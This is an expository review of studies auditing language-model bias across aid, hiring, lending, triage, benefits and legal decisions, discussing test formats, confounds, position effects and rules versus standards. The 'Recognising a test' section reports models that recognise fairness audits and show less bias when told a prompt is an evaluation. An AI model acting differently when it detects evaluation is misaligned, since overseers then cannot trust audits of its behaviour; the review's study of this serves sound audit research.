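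The evidence for the medical half of this reversal is weaker. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues picked from a larger pool the question versions about which each model was most uncertain, so the two models did not answer exactly the same questions. One might be asked about a two-day headache and the other about a week-long one. Answers near even odds are the easiest to shift, so a difference in how uncertain the chosen questions were could produce a p-value of 0.039. The benefit and political questions were not selected this way, and the gap between the models was much clearer on them.

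The average shifts were small even where sensitivity was high. In some applications, the models answered more than half of the questions differently for Black and White users, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But each question was asked at the end of thousands of conversations, enough to detect a very small difference. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400. For gender and ethnicity, the average effects on yes-or-no answers were at most roughly 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 percentage points when the model would otherwise say yes half the time. Effects of this size could fall inside an equivalence margin of ±3 points.

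The conversations are also not matched pairs. Women and men in PRISM may have chosen different topics, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Kearney and colleagues controlled for conversation type and several user characteristics, but a model could still have reacted to what people discussed rather than how they wrote. That would also be a failure of invariance, since an earlier chat about politics should not affect eligibility for a benefit, but it might need a different remedy.

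Whether the two models were biased in the same direction also depended on the application. Across identity groups, their biases had a correlation of +0.81 for political facts and +0.68 for medical advice, so the two models usually favoured the same groups. For legal information, the correlation was −0.52. This might be because the legal questions were selected separately, but the medical questions went through a similar selection and the correlation was still positive.

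The direction of bias also changed between domains within a single model. Llama3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men and was more likely to give women an answer that favoured them in a legal dispute. But it was less likely to tell women that they were eligible for government benefits, even though the prompts supplied the relevant facts and the criteria did not depend on gender. In Claude 2.0, direction had been the most consistent part of an effect across domains. An agency that tested Llama3 on legal questions and expected the same direction for benefits would have missed the disadvantage to women.

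## Is it the domain or the test?

Llama3's opposite results for women on benefits and salaries may be due to the form of the answer rather than the domain. The benefit questions required a yes or no, while the salary questions required a sum of money. Most comparisons between domains have this problem. The studies usually also differ in how they signal a person's identity, how realistic their files are and which models they test. Each of these differences is a confound, meaning that it changes along with the domain and could explain the result instead.

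Suppose a bank asks a model to approve or deny loan applicants one at a time and finds no racial gap, while an immigration office asks the same model to rank four applicants and finds a clear gap. To learn whether the domain matters, someone would also have to test the model on ranking loan applicants and on deciding immigration cases one at a time. If the gap appears in both domains when the model ranks applicants, and in neither when it decides cases one at a time, the test format caused the difference.

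### Conflicting results within hiring

Results can conflict even within one domain. When Gao and colleagues asked whether to call an applicant back, ten of thirteen models significantly favoured women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) instead asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Each of their 2,484 résumés came in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

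The question is only one possible reason for the conflict, because the models and cues also differed. Besides names and pronouns, the female versions contained words such as "empathetic" where the male versions had words such as "decisive". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptive words, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts.

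Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, removed one confound by running ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias related to occupations, but they did not agree on which models were most biased. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.07, no higher than chance. The direction of the bias also depended on the test format. Models leaned towards women when choosing between two equal candidates, and towards male stereotypes when describing people or resolving ambiguous pronouns. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, so noise accounts for some of the disagreement. Adding six weaker models made several tests more reliable, but the rankings still did not agree.

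Changing the format does not always reverse a result. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés set in Singapore, using language skills and hobbies as cues to ethnicity and gender. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women, both in direct comparisons and when models scored each résumé before shortlisting.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) used the same format for 24 kinds of decision. Twenty models had to choose between a man and a woman, and saw each pair of files twice with the genders swapped. In the twelve scenarios where being chosen was desirable, models picked the woman 56.4% of the time, and the gap was significant in all but the two medical scenarios. In the twelve where being chosen was undesirable, they picked her 48.7% of the time, and the gap was significant only in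 a scenario about a couple's quarrel. Both groups included an immigration decision, and the gap was significant when models chose whom to grant asylum but not when they chose whom to deport. An immigration office would therefore need to test asylum and deportation decisions separately.

### One set of aid requests, three formats

Lukk (2026) deliberately varied the format in *FairFund-Bench*. The benchmark has 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, written by hand and modelled on real appeals from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The claimants' names signal their race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked groups of requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group.

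Lukk presented the groups in two ways. In a transparent group, the requests were identical except for the names, so the comparison was obvious. In a disguised group, each claimant had a different story. The stories rotated among the names from one group to the next, so every race appeared equally often with each story and in each position. A racial preference would therefore show up in the averages, even though no single prompt looked like a test of bias.

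When models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When models ranked requests together, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, or about one place in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions lower, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black claimants showed no significant difference. The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and the effect is small in both tests.

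The two formats also differed in how many requests a model saw at once, since it rated requests one at a time but ranked several together. Lukk did not ask models to rate several requests side by side, so the reversal could come from the switch to ranks or from the presence of competing requests.

Format had the largest effect when models divided the money. In groups that varied race, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time when the groups were transparent, but only 2% of the time when they were disguised. The average racial gap per model rose from $36 to $121, or from 1.4% to 4.8% of the $2,500 equal share. The gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

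These are absolute gaps, which count a difference in either direction as positive, so chance alone can produce them. Suppose the amounts that two claimants in the same group received differed with a standard deviation of $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race. Over 120 groups, a model with no racial preference would still show an absolute gap of about $73 on average. Equal splitting removes this noise from the transparent groups, so part of the rise to $121 may not be bias.

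Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They compared the range of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. But chance alone makes the range of six scores about 2.25 times as large as the difference between two.

### Who deserves help

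Lukk also varied the cause of each claimant's hardship, following welfare deservingness theory. This is a body of research on whom the public considers worthy of support, which the sociologist Wim van Oorschot organised around five criteria, known by the initials CARIN:

- **Control:** people judge claimants more favourably if the hardship was not their own fault.
- **Attitude:** gratitude helps a claimant's case.
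- **Reciprocity:** so does having contributed to others, or trying to.
- **Identity:** people favour claimants they see as similar to themselves.
- **Need:** greater hardship creates a stronger claim.

*Which criteria guide constructions of 'deservingness' in public policy?* (Policy & Politics, 2025) argues that the same criteria can explain how people view groups affected by other public policies. If models have learned these criteria, the criteria could influence their decisions in areas well beyond charity.

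The causes in the benchmark mainly test the effect of the claimant's control over what happened. In one version of a rent request, the claimant loses a job after months of weak sales. In others, the claimant quits hoping to find something better, or is fired for missing shifts because of drinking. Another version adds that the claimant has started treatment and is now sober.

Models responded much as the theory predicts. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had made a poor choice, who received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Evidence of recovery added $795 on average, or about $586 if one model, Grok 4.20, is excluded.

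Lukk describes the effects of cause as roughly ten times the size of the demographic effects, but that ratio depends on the format. The dollar figures for cause come from transparent groups, where they are 13 to 22 times the racial gap of $36. In a smaller sample of disguised groups, the median model gave claimants with an outside cause only $165 more than those who had made a poor choice, and gave $100 more for recovery. These amounts are close to the disguised racial gap of $121, although a median and an average of absolute gaps are not strictly comparable. The $165 gap also depended on the prompt's wording, rising to $280 when the prompt mentioned need and to $381 when it mentioned merit.

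A charity may reasonably consider the cause of hardship, and the prompts gave no rules for setting "funding priority". But a welfare office that must pay everyone below a set income could not use a model that gave less to people who drink. The aid results are a reason for such an office to vary the cause of hardship in its tests, as well as names.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

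Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, then tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking carried over to three other domains. They kept the 40 names from the aid study, the five-point rating scale and the disguised rankings, and added yes-or-no decisions. They replaced the aid requests with résumés, credit files and emergency cases, twelve of each, from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues. Including several follow-up tests, they sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

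They planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts in three formats and three domains. With that many tests, about two would look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter threshold, which none of the 36 met. In their main test, the gap between Black and White job applicants differed by 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking. The interval, −0.15 to +0.17, was wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in the aid study.

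The ratings are more informative because they are more precise.

| Decision | Black minus White (rating points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, original fourteen models | +0.09 | +0.05 to +0.14 |
| Aid, rerun with five newer models | +0.193 | −0.133 to +0.544 |
| Hiring | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Lending | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 |
| Triage | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 |

In hiring and lending, Black applicants had an advantage about half the size of the one in the aid study. The lending result had a p-value of about 0.002, which would be convincing for a single planned test, but the smallest of the 36 p-values had to be below about 0.0014 to count as significant. These results are better evidence of a small advantage than of none. In all three domains, the data rule out an advantage as large as the original 0.09.

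The table also allows a cleaner comparison of domains than most audits do, because lending and triage had the same rating prompt, names and models and differed only in their files. The advantage was 0.042 points larger in lending, with an interval of about +0.008 to +0.076. This comparison was not among the planned tests, and each domain had only twelve files. It suggests that a real difference between domains can exist when the test stays the same, but that it can be very small.

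### A narrower null result for ranking

The first ranking results in hiring were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the size found in the aid study. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected 600 more disguised rankings, bringing the total to five times the original number, and tested the result against an equivalence margin of 0.067 positions. The gap between Black and White applicants was 0.008 positions, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.052 in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran did not extend the lending and triage rankings, which could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the study could have missed a penalty of the size found in the aid study in both domains.

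Even for hiring, the extended test rules out less than it first appears to. The margin of 0.067 comes from the penalty for Asian claimants, but the test compared Black and White applicants. Black claimants had shown no ranking penalty in the aid study either. The test therefore shows that Black applicants do not suffer a penalty of that size in these hiring files, but it provides much less evidence about Asian applicants, for whom the original reversal was clearest.

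To check whether their analysis could detect a disparity, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial ones in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 standard deviations of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25. When they planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close to the true values, but the intervals included zero. The penalty in the aid study was about 0.06 standard deviations, so the analysis would have caught a large bias, but not one of the size in dispute.

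They also reran the original aid requests on the five newer models. Asian claimants again ranked lower, by 0.064 positions, and Black claimants again received higher ratings. Both effects run in the same direction as in the original study, which weakly suggests that the aid materials, rather than the older models, produced the reversal. But both intervals include zero, and the rerun is too imprecise to show that the models treat aid and hiring differently. The Black advantage in ratings was 0.146 points larger for aid than for hiring, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.5. If the materials are responsible, the cause could be charity as a subject or the narrative style of the requests.

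The ranking instructions also differed. Lukk required a separate rank for every claimant, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. A strict ranking can reveal a model's slight lean towards one of two otherwise identical files, which a tie would hide. With ties allowed, the newer models tied every transparent group, so those rankings provide no estimate of bias.

Ties cannot easily explain the disguised results, because the newer models produced no ties in those groups. A difference in the files may matter more. Each disguised hiring group combined applicants of four levels of quality, and quality largely determined their order. The aid study used stories of roughly equal merit, so a small preference could more easily change a claimant's place. The hiring result therefore offers less reassurance to an employer choosing among four nearly equal finalists, since that choice is closer to the aid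 design.

### Position and other effects of the test

The order of the files had a clearer effect than any name. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first applicant in a disguised group gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. This difference is not statistically significant, so the study shows only that position can matter about as much as identity. Rozado also found that models favored the first candidate, picking them 57.2% of the time, when being chosen was desirable, but this preference was weak or absent when the outcome was undesirable.

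Both studies rotated the order, so position did not distort their estimates of bias. In practice, though, favoring applicants because of their position would itself be unfair. If an immigration office listed applicants alphabetically and asked a model to rank them, people with names early in the alphabet could gain an advantage that testing the model on one file at a time would not detect.

A mistake in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests shows how easily a test can create a gap. They reworded the rating instructions, and under one version Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. But the assignment schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under the old and new wording, the effect of the wording on the gap fell to 0.01 points.

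### Recognising a test

Models may also behave differently because a prompt looks like a test. Lukk suggests this as one explanation for the equal splits. Lukk also notes that models almost never split the money equally when the requests differed in the cause of hardship. This contrast might mean training has made them careful about race and gender in particular. But the cause of hardship is arguably relevant to a request for aid, so the comparison is not ideal.

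Vohra and Ravikiran used a better test, in which some groups contained files that were identical except for an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. Models also tied the files in all of these groups, so equal treatment was not specific to race. It may be the right answer whenever files don't differ in any relevant way.

They then showed each model its earlier request and asked about its purpose. The answers depended heavily on how they asked.

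| Files in the request | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness or bias test, own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for race | 100% | 89% |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised racial comparison | 70% | 2% |
| Similar files with no racial comparison | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice question listed "a test of fairness" as an option, which evidently led many models to choose it even when the files contained no racial comparison. The answers in the models' own words suggest that disguising an audit works. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found a related problem: a question that measures recognition well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

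Recognition and identical files always occurred together in these groups, so the study cannot show whether recognition caused the ties. Experiments that change only the appearance of the prompt provide more direct evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that, in a donation task, telling models the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models shown.

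Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to choose pronouns for people with traits such as long hair or a moustache. When the prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question, the models used "they" more often and "he" less often. Small changes to the prompts of earlier studies often altered or reversed the bias those studies had found. These tasks are not institutional decisions, but the results mean that a transparent audit of loan decisions and a disguised audit of visa decisions could disagree even if a model treated both kinds of applicant alike.

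### Realistic details within one domain

A finding can also fail to carry over from a simple test to a realistic one in the same domain. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a hiring test in which models saw a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. Racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

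Adding details about Meta raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but removing those phrases left the gaps about the same size.

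Other parts of the prompt also affected the result. The gaps in the three commercial models disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, and returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the selective test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so for Claude the model changed along with the instruction. Selectivity also changes how many candidates are close to the decision boundary, which can alter a gap.

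Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent identity changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that in a Japanese hiring test, an instruction to ignore names and gender did not remove an advantage for women in either finance or healthcare.

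A different remedy carried over better. Karvonen and Marks used short invented cases from Tamkin and colleagues to find patterns in four open models' internal activity that distinguished Black from White people and men from women. They then shifted that activity to a neutral midpoint while the models read real résumés. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points even with the company details included. They tested the method only on hiring.

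## Clear rules and open-ended standards

In most of the tests in which models ignored hardship stories, the models had only to apply rules. A rule settles in advance which facts decide a case, as when a lender requires a credit score of at least 680. A standard leaves some of that work to whoever decides the case, who may have to judge whether a student has made "substantial progress" or whether a spouse would suffer "extreme hardship". One argument for expecting less invariance in immigration, sentencing and welfare has three premises:

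1. When a threshold settles a case, irrelevant content has no room to affect the decision.
2. When a standard applies, the same content can tip the judgement.
3. Immigration, sentencing and welfare use more standards, and more exceptions to their rules, than lending, triage and grading do.

If all three are true, an audit of loan files will overstate how well a model ignores hardship stories in a visa office.

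### Applying a threshold

The first premise is true of a correct decision, but a model can still apply a threshold incorrectly. A story can't change a score of 672 to 680, but the model has to compare the two numbers, and a weak model may get the comparison wrong. Llama-3-8B drifted by about 17 points on the naturalization rule, in a case that only required comparing a number of days with 913.

Results from more capable models support the premise, even when the numbers are very close. Chun and Elkins tested what they intended as an ambiguous case, a loan applicant who barely met every criterion. The applicant had a credit score of exactly 680, debt payments of 39.8% of income (the maximum was 40%) and a stated income 4.94% away from the documented figure (the limit was 5%). The models approved the loan in every valid answer, with or without the story. A score of 680 satisfies "at least 680"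 as fully as 750 does, so a case can be close to a legal cut-off and still be far from the model's decision boundary.

Many thresholds also depend on an earlier judgement. A rule may require a sponsor to earn 125% of the poverty guideline, but an officer may first have to decide whether irregular payments from a relative count as income. Basu and Chakraborty's fixed rubrics had the same weakness, because a model chose the categories before a program added up the points.

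### Judging "substantial progress"

The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from three cases that Chun and Elkins added because their nine main cases all had clear answers. The eight models decided each case about 20 times with a hardship story of middle intensity and 20 times with neutral text.

| Case | What the model had to judge | Approved or prioritised | Drift (points) | 95% interval |
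|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade appeal | Whether a 40% complete assignment shows "substantial progress" | 76.7% | +8.2 | −1.5 to +17.9 |
| Loan | Nothing, since the applicant meets every threshold | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |
| Triage | Whether intermittent confusion is serious enough | 74.3% | −0.6 | −11.1 to +10.6 |
| All three | | 84.5% | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The overall drift of +2.3 points is misleadingly low because it includes the loan case, which left no room for judgment. The other two cases average +3.8 points, with an interval of roughly −3.5 to +11, which is compatible with either no effect or an effect several times the ±3 margin.

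The drift in the grade appeal came mainly from two models. With the story, the approval rate rose by 50 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 36.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average change across all eight models was +8.2 points, so the other six must have moved the other way by an average of about 3.5 points. With only 20 answers per version, the margin of error for a single model can be almost 30 points, and these are the two most striking results among 24 combinations of model and case. Chun and Elkins therefore treat the result as a reason for a preregistered study, not as a finding.

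Grok's result would matter more than Llama-3-8B's if it held up. Llama-3-8B had trouble even with thresholds, but Grok passed every positive control in the immigration cases and showed no drift. A buyer relying on those results would have had no warning that a story could sway Grok when it had to interpret a vague phrase.

The triage case gives reason to doubt the premise. The models were about as divided over it as over the grade appeal, yet the story had no visible effect. So uncertainty may be necessary for drift but not sufficient. But the difference between the two cases is uncertain, at 8.8 points with an interval of about −6 to +23.

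Even a confirmed drift in the grade appeal would have two possible explanations. Open-ended standards might make a model more responsive to emotion, or they might reveal a responsiveness it already had. The second is possible because, as with Claude 2.0's discrimination scores, the same shift in log-odds changes the approval rate much less when a model is already nearly certain. A shift that raised approvals from 73% to 81% in the grade appeal would raise them only from 1% to 1.6% in a clear-cut loan file, so a near-zero drift on such files does not rule out a shift that would change approvals substantially elsewhere.

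Models that play jurors also respond to emotional content. A juror's task is close to applying a standard, since no formula determines when evidence is strong enough. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that the effect of a defendant's statement on simulated jurors' severity scores depended on emotion, remorse and how well the defendant's background matched the juror's ideology, though some jurors apparently became more distrustful. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and required more evidence to convict, but they showed some of the same psychological biases. So a model can be very consistent from one run to the next and still respond to something it should ignore.

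In both experiments, however, the researchers asked the models to act as jurors. A model that imitates a juror well will imitate the juror's biases too, and it might behave differently when asked to apply the law as an official.

### Visas with thresholds and loans with discretion

Several domains use both thresholds and standards, although the third premise treats each domain as using only one kind of decision. US immigration law contains many thresholds, and Chun and Elkins found five for their immigration cases. The main US food assistance programme sets income limits, but it also penalises people who leave a job without "good cause", which is a standard. A mandatory minimum sentence works like a threshold, while a judge who can choose any sentence between two and six years must apply a standard. Lending also involves standards when a bank lets its officers approve a borrower who narrowly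 misses the criteria.

A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. Posner and Saran argue that the law seldom settles important disputes by a single measurable quantity. In their example, bail, New York tells judges to consider only a defendant's flight risk, while most states require them to weigh several factors. Even under New York's narrow criterion, judges must make a prediction, and many also consider the seriousness of the crime, although the statute excludes it.

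Exceptions matter as much as the main rules because they can require judgement even when the main rule is clear. Comparing dates shows whether an applicant missed the asylum deadline, but deciding whether to grant an exception means judging what happened to them. Chun and Elkins left rules that rely heavily on waivers out of their immigration cases, along with rebuttable presumptions, which hold unless the applicant produces evidence against them. Under such rules, an emotional story could supply real evidence, but testing invariance requires a story that is irrelevant to the decision.

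That was a sound reason, but it removed exactly the cases in which the argument predicts trouble.

An office's overall average could also hide the problem. Suppose 80 of every 100 applications are decided by a threshold, with no drift, and 20 depend on a discretionary exception, with a drift of 8.2 points as in the grade appeal. The average drift is then 1.6 points, well within a ±3 margin, but the applicants who most need a careful judgement face a drift almost three times the margin. The office would learn more by auditing the exceptions separately than by adding visa categories to a test of thresholds.

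### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

The main evidence against the second premise comes from experiments that gave language models the same cases as judges. In the war crimes appeal given to GPT-4o, the legal question was whether someone who aids an army must have "specifically directed" that aid towards its crimes. Posner and Saran ran each of four versions of the case 25 times, pairing a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a precedent for upholding or reversing the conviction.

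GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent favoured upholding them and about 76% when the precedent favoured reversal. The law allowed it not to always follow the precedent, which was persuasive rather than binding.

The defendant's character made less difference. GPT-4o upheld the conviction about 6 points less often when the defendant was unsympathetic, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The experiment shows no sign that sympathy helped defendants, since the difference runs the other way, but it is too small to rule out an effect of more than 3 points in either direction.

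To make GPT-4o more responsive, Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o then mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation but dismissed this work as irrelevant to guilt. They also asked it to decide as a legal realist, someone who believes that judges should and do consider more than formal law. In that role, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the existing rule.

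One change did produce a sympathy effect. When the prompt cast the model as a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been correct, its answers differed significantly between the two defendants (p = 0.012). Posner and Saran describe the model as more likely to endorse the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, the reverse of the judges' tendency. In either direction, the effect is a failure of invariance, because it appeared when the model's role changed within the same case.

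The result also varied between models. GPT-4o could not accept the full documents, so it read summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. None of the seven runs that used summaries showed a sympathy effect. Four of the eight that used the full documents did. These were both runs with Llama 4 Scout, one of the two with GPT-4.1, and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the effect was reversed.

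Posner and Saran suggest that summarising removed the subtle cues about the defendant. This does not fit their design, because those cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the parties' briefs, which every model received in full. Differences between the models are a simpler explanation, although a full trial judgment of roughly 164,000 words could also change how a model uses the rest of the file.

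### A car accident under a rule and a standard

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested rules and standards directly by repeating an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann. Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 US federal judges to decide a case about a car accident. A passenger is severely injured and sues the driver, her friend. A court has valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law, as it then stood, capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

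The experiment varied three things:

- **The court.** Wyoming has a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann designed the materials so that this would be the state where both parties lived.
- **The location.** Either the accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
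- **The sympathetic party.** Either the injured passenger or the driver had the more appealing background. One party might be a paramedic, for example, and the other a drug dealer.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the original materials, including the parties' arguments and the cited cases, and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. The model chose the expected law in all 200 runs. They also tested seven other models.

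| Decision-maker | Chose the expected law | Rule compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | More often under the rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | More often under the rule |
| o4-mini | 79% | No significant difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | More often under the rule |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No significant difference |
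| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Never under the rule, always under the standard |
| Federal judges | 52% | 77% under the rule, 45% under the standard |

(The last two percentages for the judges give equal weight to the four versions in each court. The overall figure is closer to 45% because more judges received the South Dakota versions.)

The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are good evidence that a standard does not necessarily make a model erratic or responsive to sympathy. Three other models did depart from the expected law more often under the standard, as the second premise predicts. GPT-4.1's results show that a clear rule does not guarantee that a model will apply the expected law either. It apparently treated the parties' shared home state as the right answer in both courts, even though Wyoming's rule was explicit.

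Posner and Saran report no sympathy effect in any model or in the judges, but for the judges this means only that the effect was not statistically significant. The judges chose the Kansas cap about 21 points more often when the driver was the sympathetic party, with an interval of −9 to +52. That interval includes large effects, so the experiment cannot show that GPT-5 was less affected by sympathy than the judges.

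GPT-5's result also has limits. Under the standard, it gave 50 answers with a sympathetic passenger and 50 with a sympathetic driver. Even with no departures, a common method gives a 95% interval of about −7 to +7 points for the difference, which is wider than the ±3 margin. More runs would easily narrow the interval, but they would still concern one accident.

The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the expected answer required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, whatever her character, so something other than sympathy may have influenced them. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which fits the idea that a standard makes it easier to act on such a view. GPT-4o and both Llama models also tended to avoid the cap. A researcher who varied only the parties'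 backgrounds would have missed this influence.

### Did the standard have one right answer?

The accident experiment tests accuracy only if South Dakota law required the court to choose the parties' home state. Posner and Saran doubt that it did. The standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of injury, the place of the conduct and the centre of the parties' relationship. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, and dismissed the shared home state as "trivial". If that was a legitimate use of discretion, the scores of 45% for the judges and 100% for GPT-5 measure agreement with one reasonable view rather than accuracy.

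The materials strongly supported that view. They included two decisions in which South Dakota's highest court had applied the law of the parties' home state, and a commentary that recommended doing so when damages are in dispute. A standard with this much guidance works almost like a rule. The students' appeals officer in the ambiguous grade appeal had no such guidance, because the prompt didn't explain how much progress counted as "substantial".

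This difference could explain why GPT-5 was perfectly stable while two models moved sharply in the grade appeal, although the models and the type of story also differed. An auditor could test the explanation by adding two earlier decisions to the grade appeal, one accepting a draft that was 45% complete and one rejecting a draft that was 30% complete. If the drift disappeared, the lack of guidance would explain it better than the use of an open-ended standard. An immigration office could then reduce drift by giving the model relevant past decisions.

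The accident case also confounds the form of the law with its content. Wyoming and South Dakota differ in whether they use a rule or a standard, but they also point to different states. GPT-4.1's tendency to choose the home state comes from the content of the law, though it could be mistaken for an effect of form. A cleaner experiment would compare "apply the law of the state where both parties live" with a looser standard that pointed to the same state.

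### Law or justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases where following the rule conflicts with doing justice in the particular circumstances and no answer is demonstrably correct. In six experiments with short written cases, totaling about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges.

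People balanced law and justice, while the models followed whichever one the prompt specified. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their stated reasons, and those instructed to decide according to justice disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalistic, but they remained much more rigid than people.

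These results count against the second premise in one respect, since the models did not become more lenient merely because fairness favoured leniency. But they also give another reason why a finding may not carry over. If a model disregards circumstances under one instruction and legal rules under another, its invariance depends on the prompt as well as the domain. A bank might tell a model to "apply the lending criteria", while a welfare office tells the same model to "reach a fair outcome". The welfare office could not then rely on the bank's audit, because the model would no longer behave as it did under the bank's prompt.

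The finding about precedents also weakens the suggestion that past decisions would stabilise a model in the grade appeal. But the models in these experiments already followed the rules closely, so there was little drift for precedents to remove.

In related research on contracts, Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* reports that people sometimes give up a legal right or share a loss when the other party faces real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right. A landlord's legal department might welcome that result, but a public body with a duty to consider hardship would have reason to worry about it.

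### One story in three files

Whether a model should respond to hardship depends on the decision. Suppose a woman writes that her husband has kidney failure, needs dialysis three times a week and relies on her to get there. She describes the nights she has spent afraid of losing him. The same letter could appear in three files:

- **A mortgage application.** Her credit score is 672, so under the lender's rules the decision should be a denial with or without the letter.
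- **An application for a hardship waiver.** She has to show that refusal would cause extreme hardship to her husband, who is a citizen, so his illness and his dependence on her are now the main evidence. If a model refuses the waiver without the letter and also refuses it with a well-documented letter that meets the legal test, its invariance is an error.
- **A sentencing hearing.** A court has convicted her of theft and can choose from a range of sentences. Her husband's illness doesn't change whether she stole, but the court may take her caring duties into account when it sets the sentence. If the sentence is the same with and without this information, the model may have ignored a legitimate reason for leniency.

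In the waiver and the sentencing hearing, part of the letter is still irrelevant. The dialysis matters, but the quality of the writing does not, and another applicant with the same circumstances and less skill with words should get the same result. An audit therefore needs three versions of the file: one with neutral text, one that states the facts of the hardship plainly, and one that states the same facts movingly. It can then separate two effects:

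effect of the facts = approval rate with plain facts − approval rate with neutral text

effect of the wording = approval rate with moving account − approval rate with plain facts

The next table shows invented approval rates for a waiver application that deserves approval once the facts are known.

| Model | Neutral text | Plain facts | Moving account | Effect of facts | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
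| Rigid | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Robust | 5% | 90% | 90% | +85 | 0 |
| Swayed by wording | 5% | 30% | 90% | +25 | +60 |

An audit like the bank's, which compares only a moving story with neutral text, would give the rigid model a perfect score of zero. The robust model and the one swayed by wording would both show a drift of +85. The office would therefore reject the robust model, the best of the three, and might buy the rigid one, the worst.

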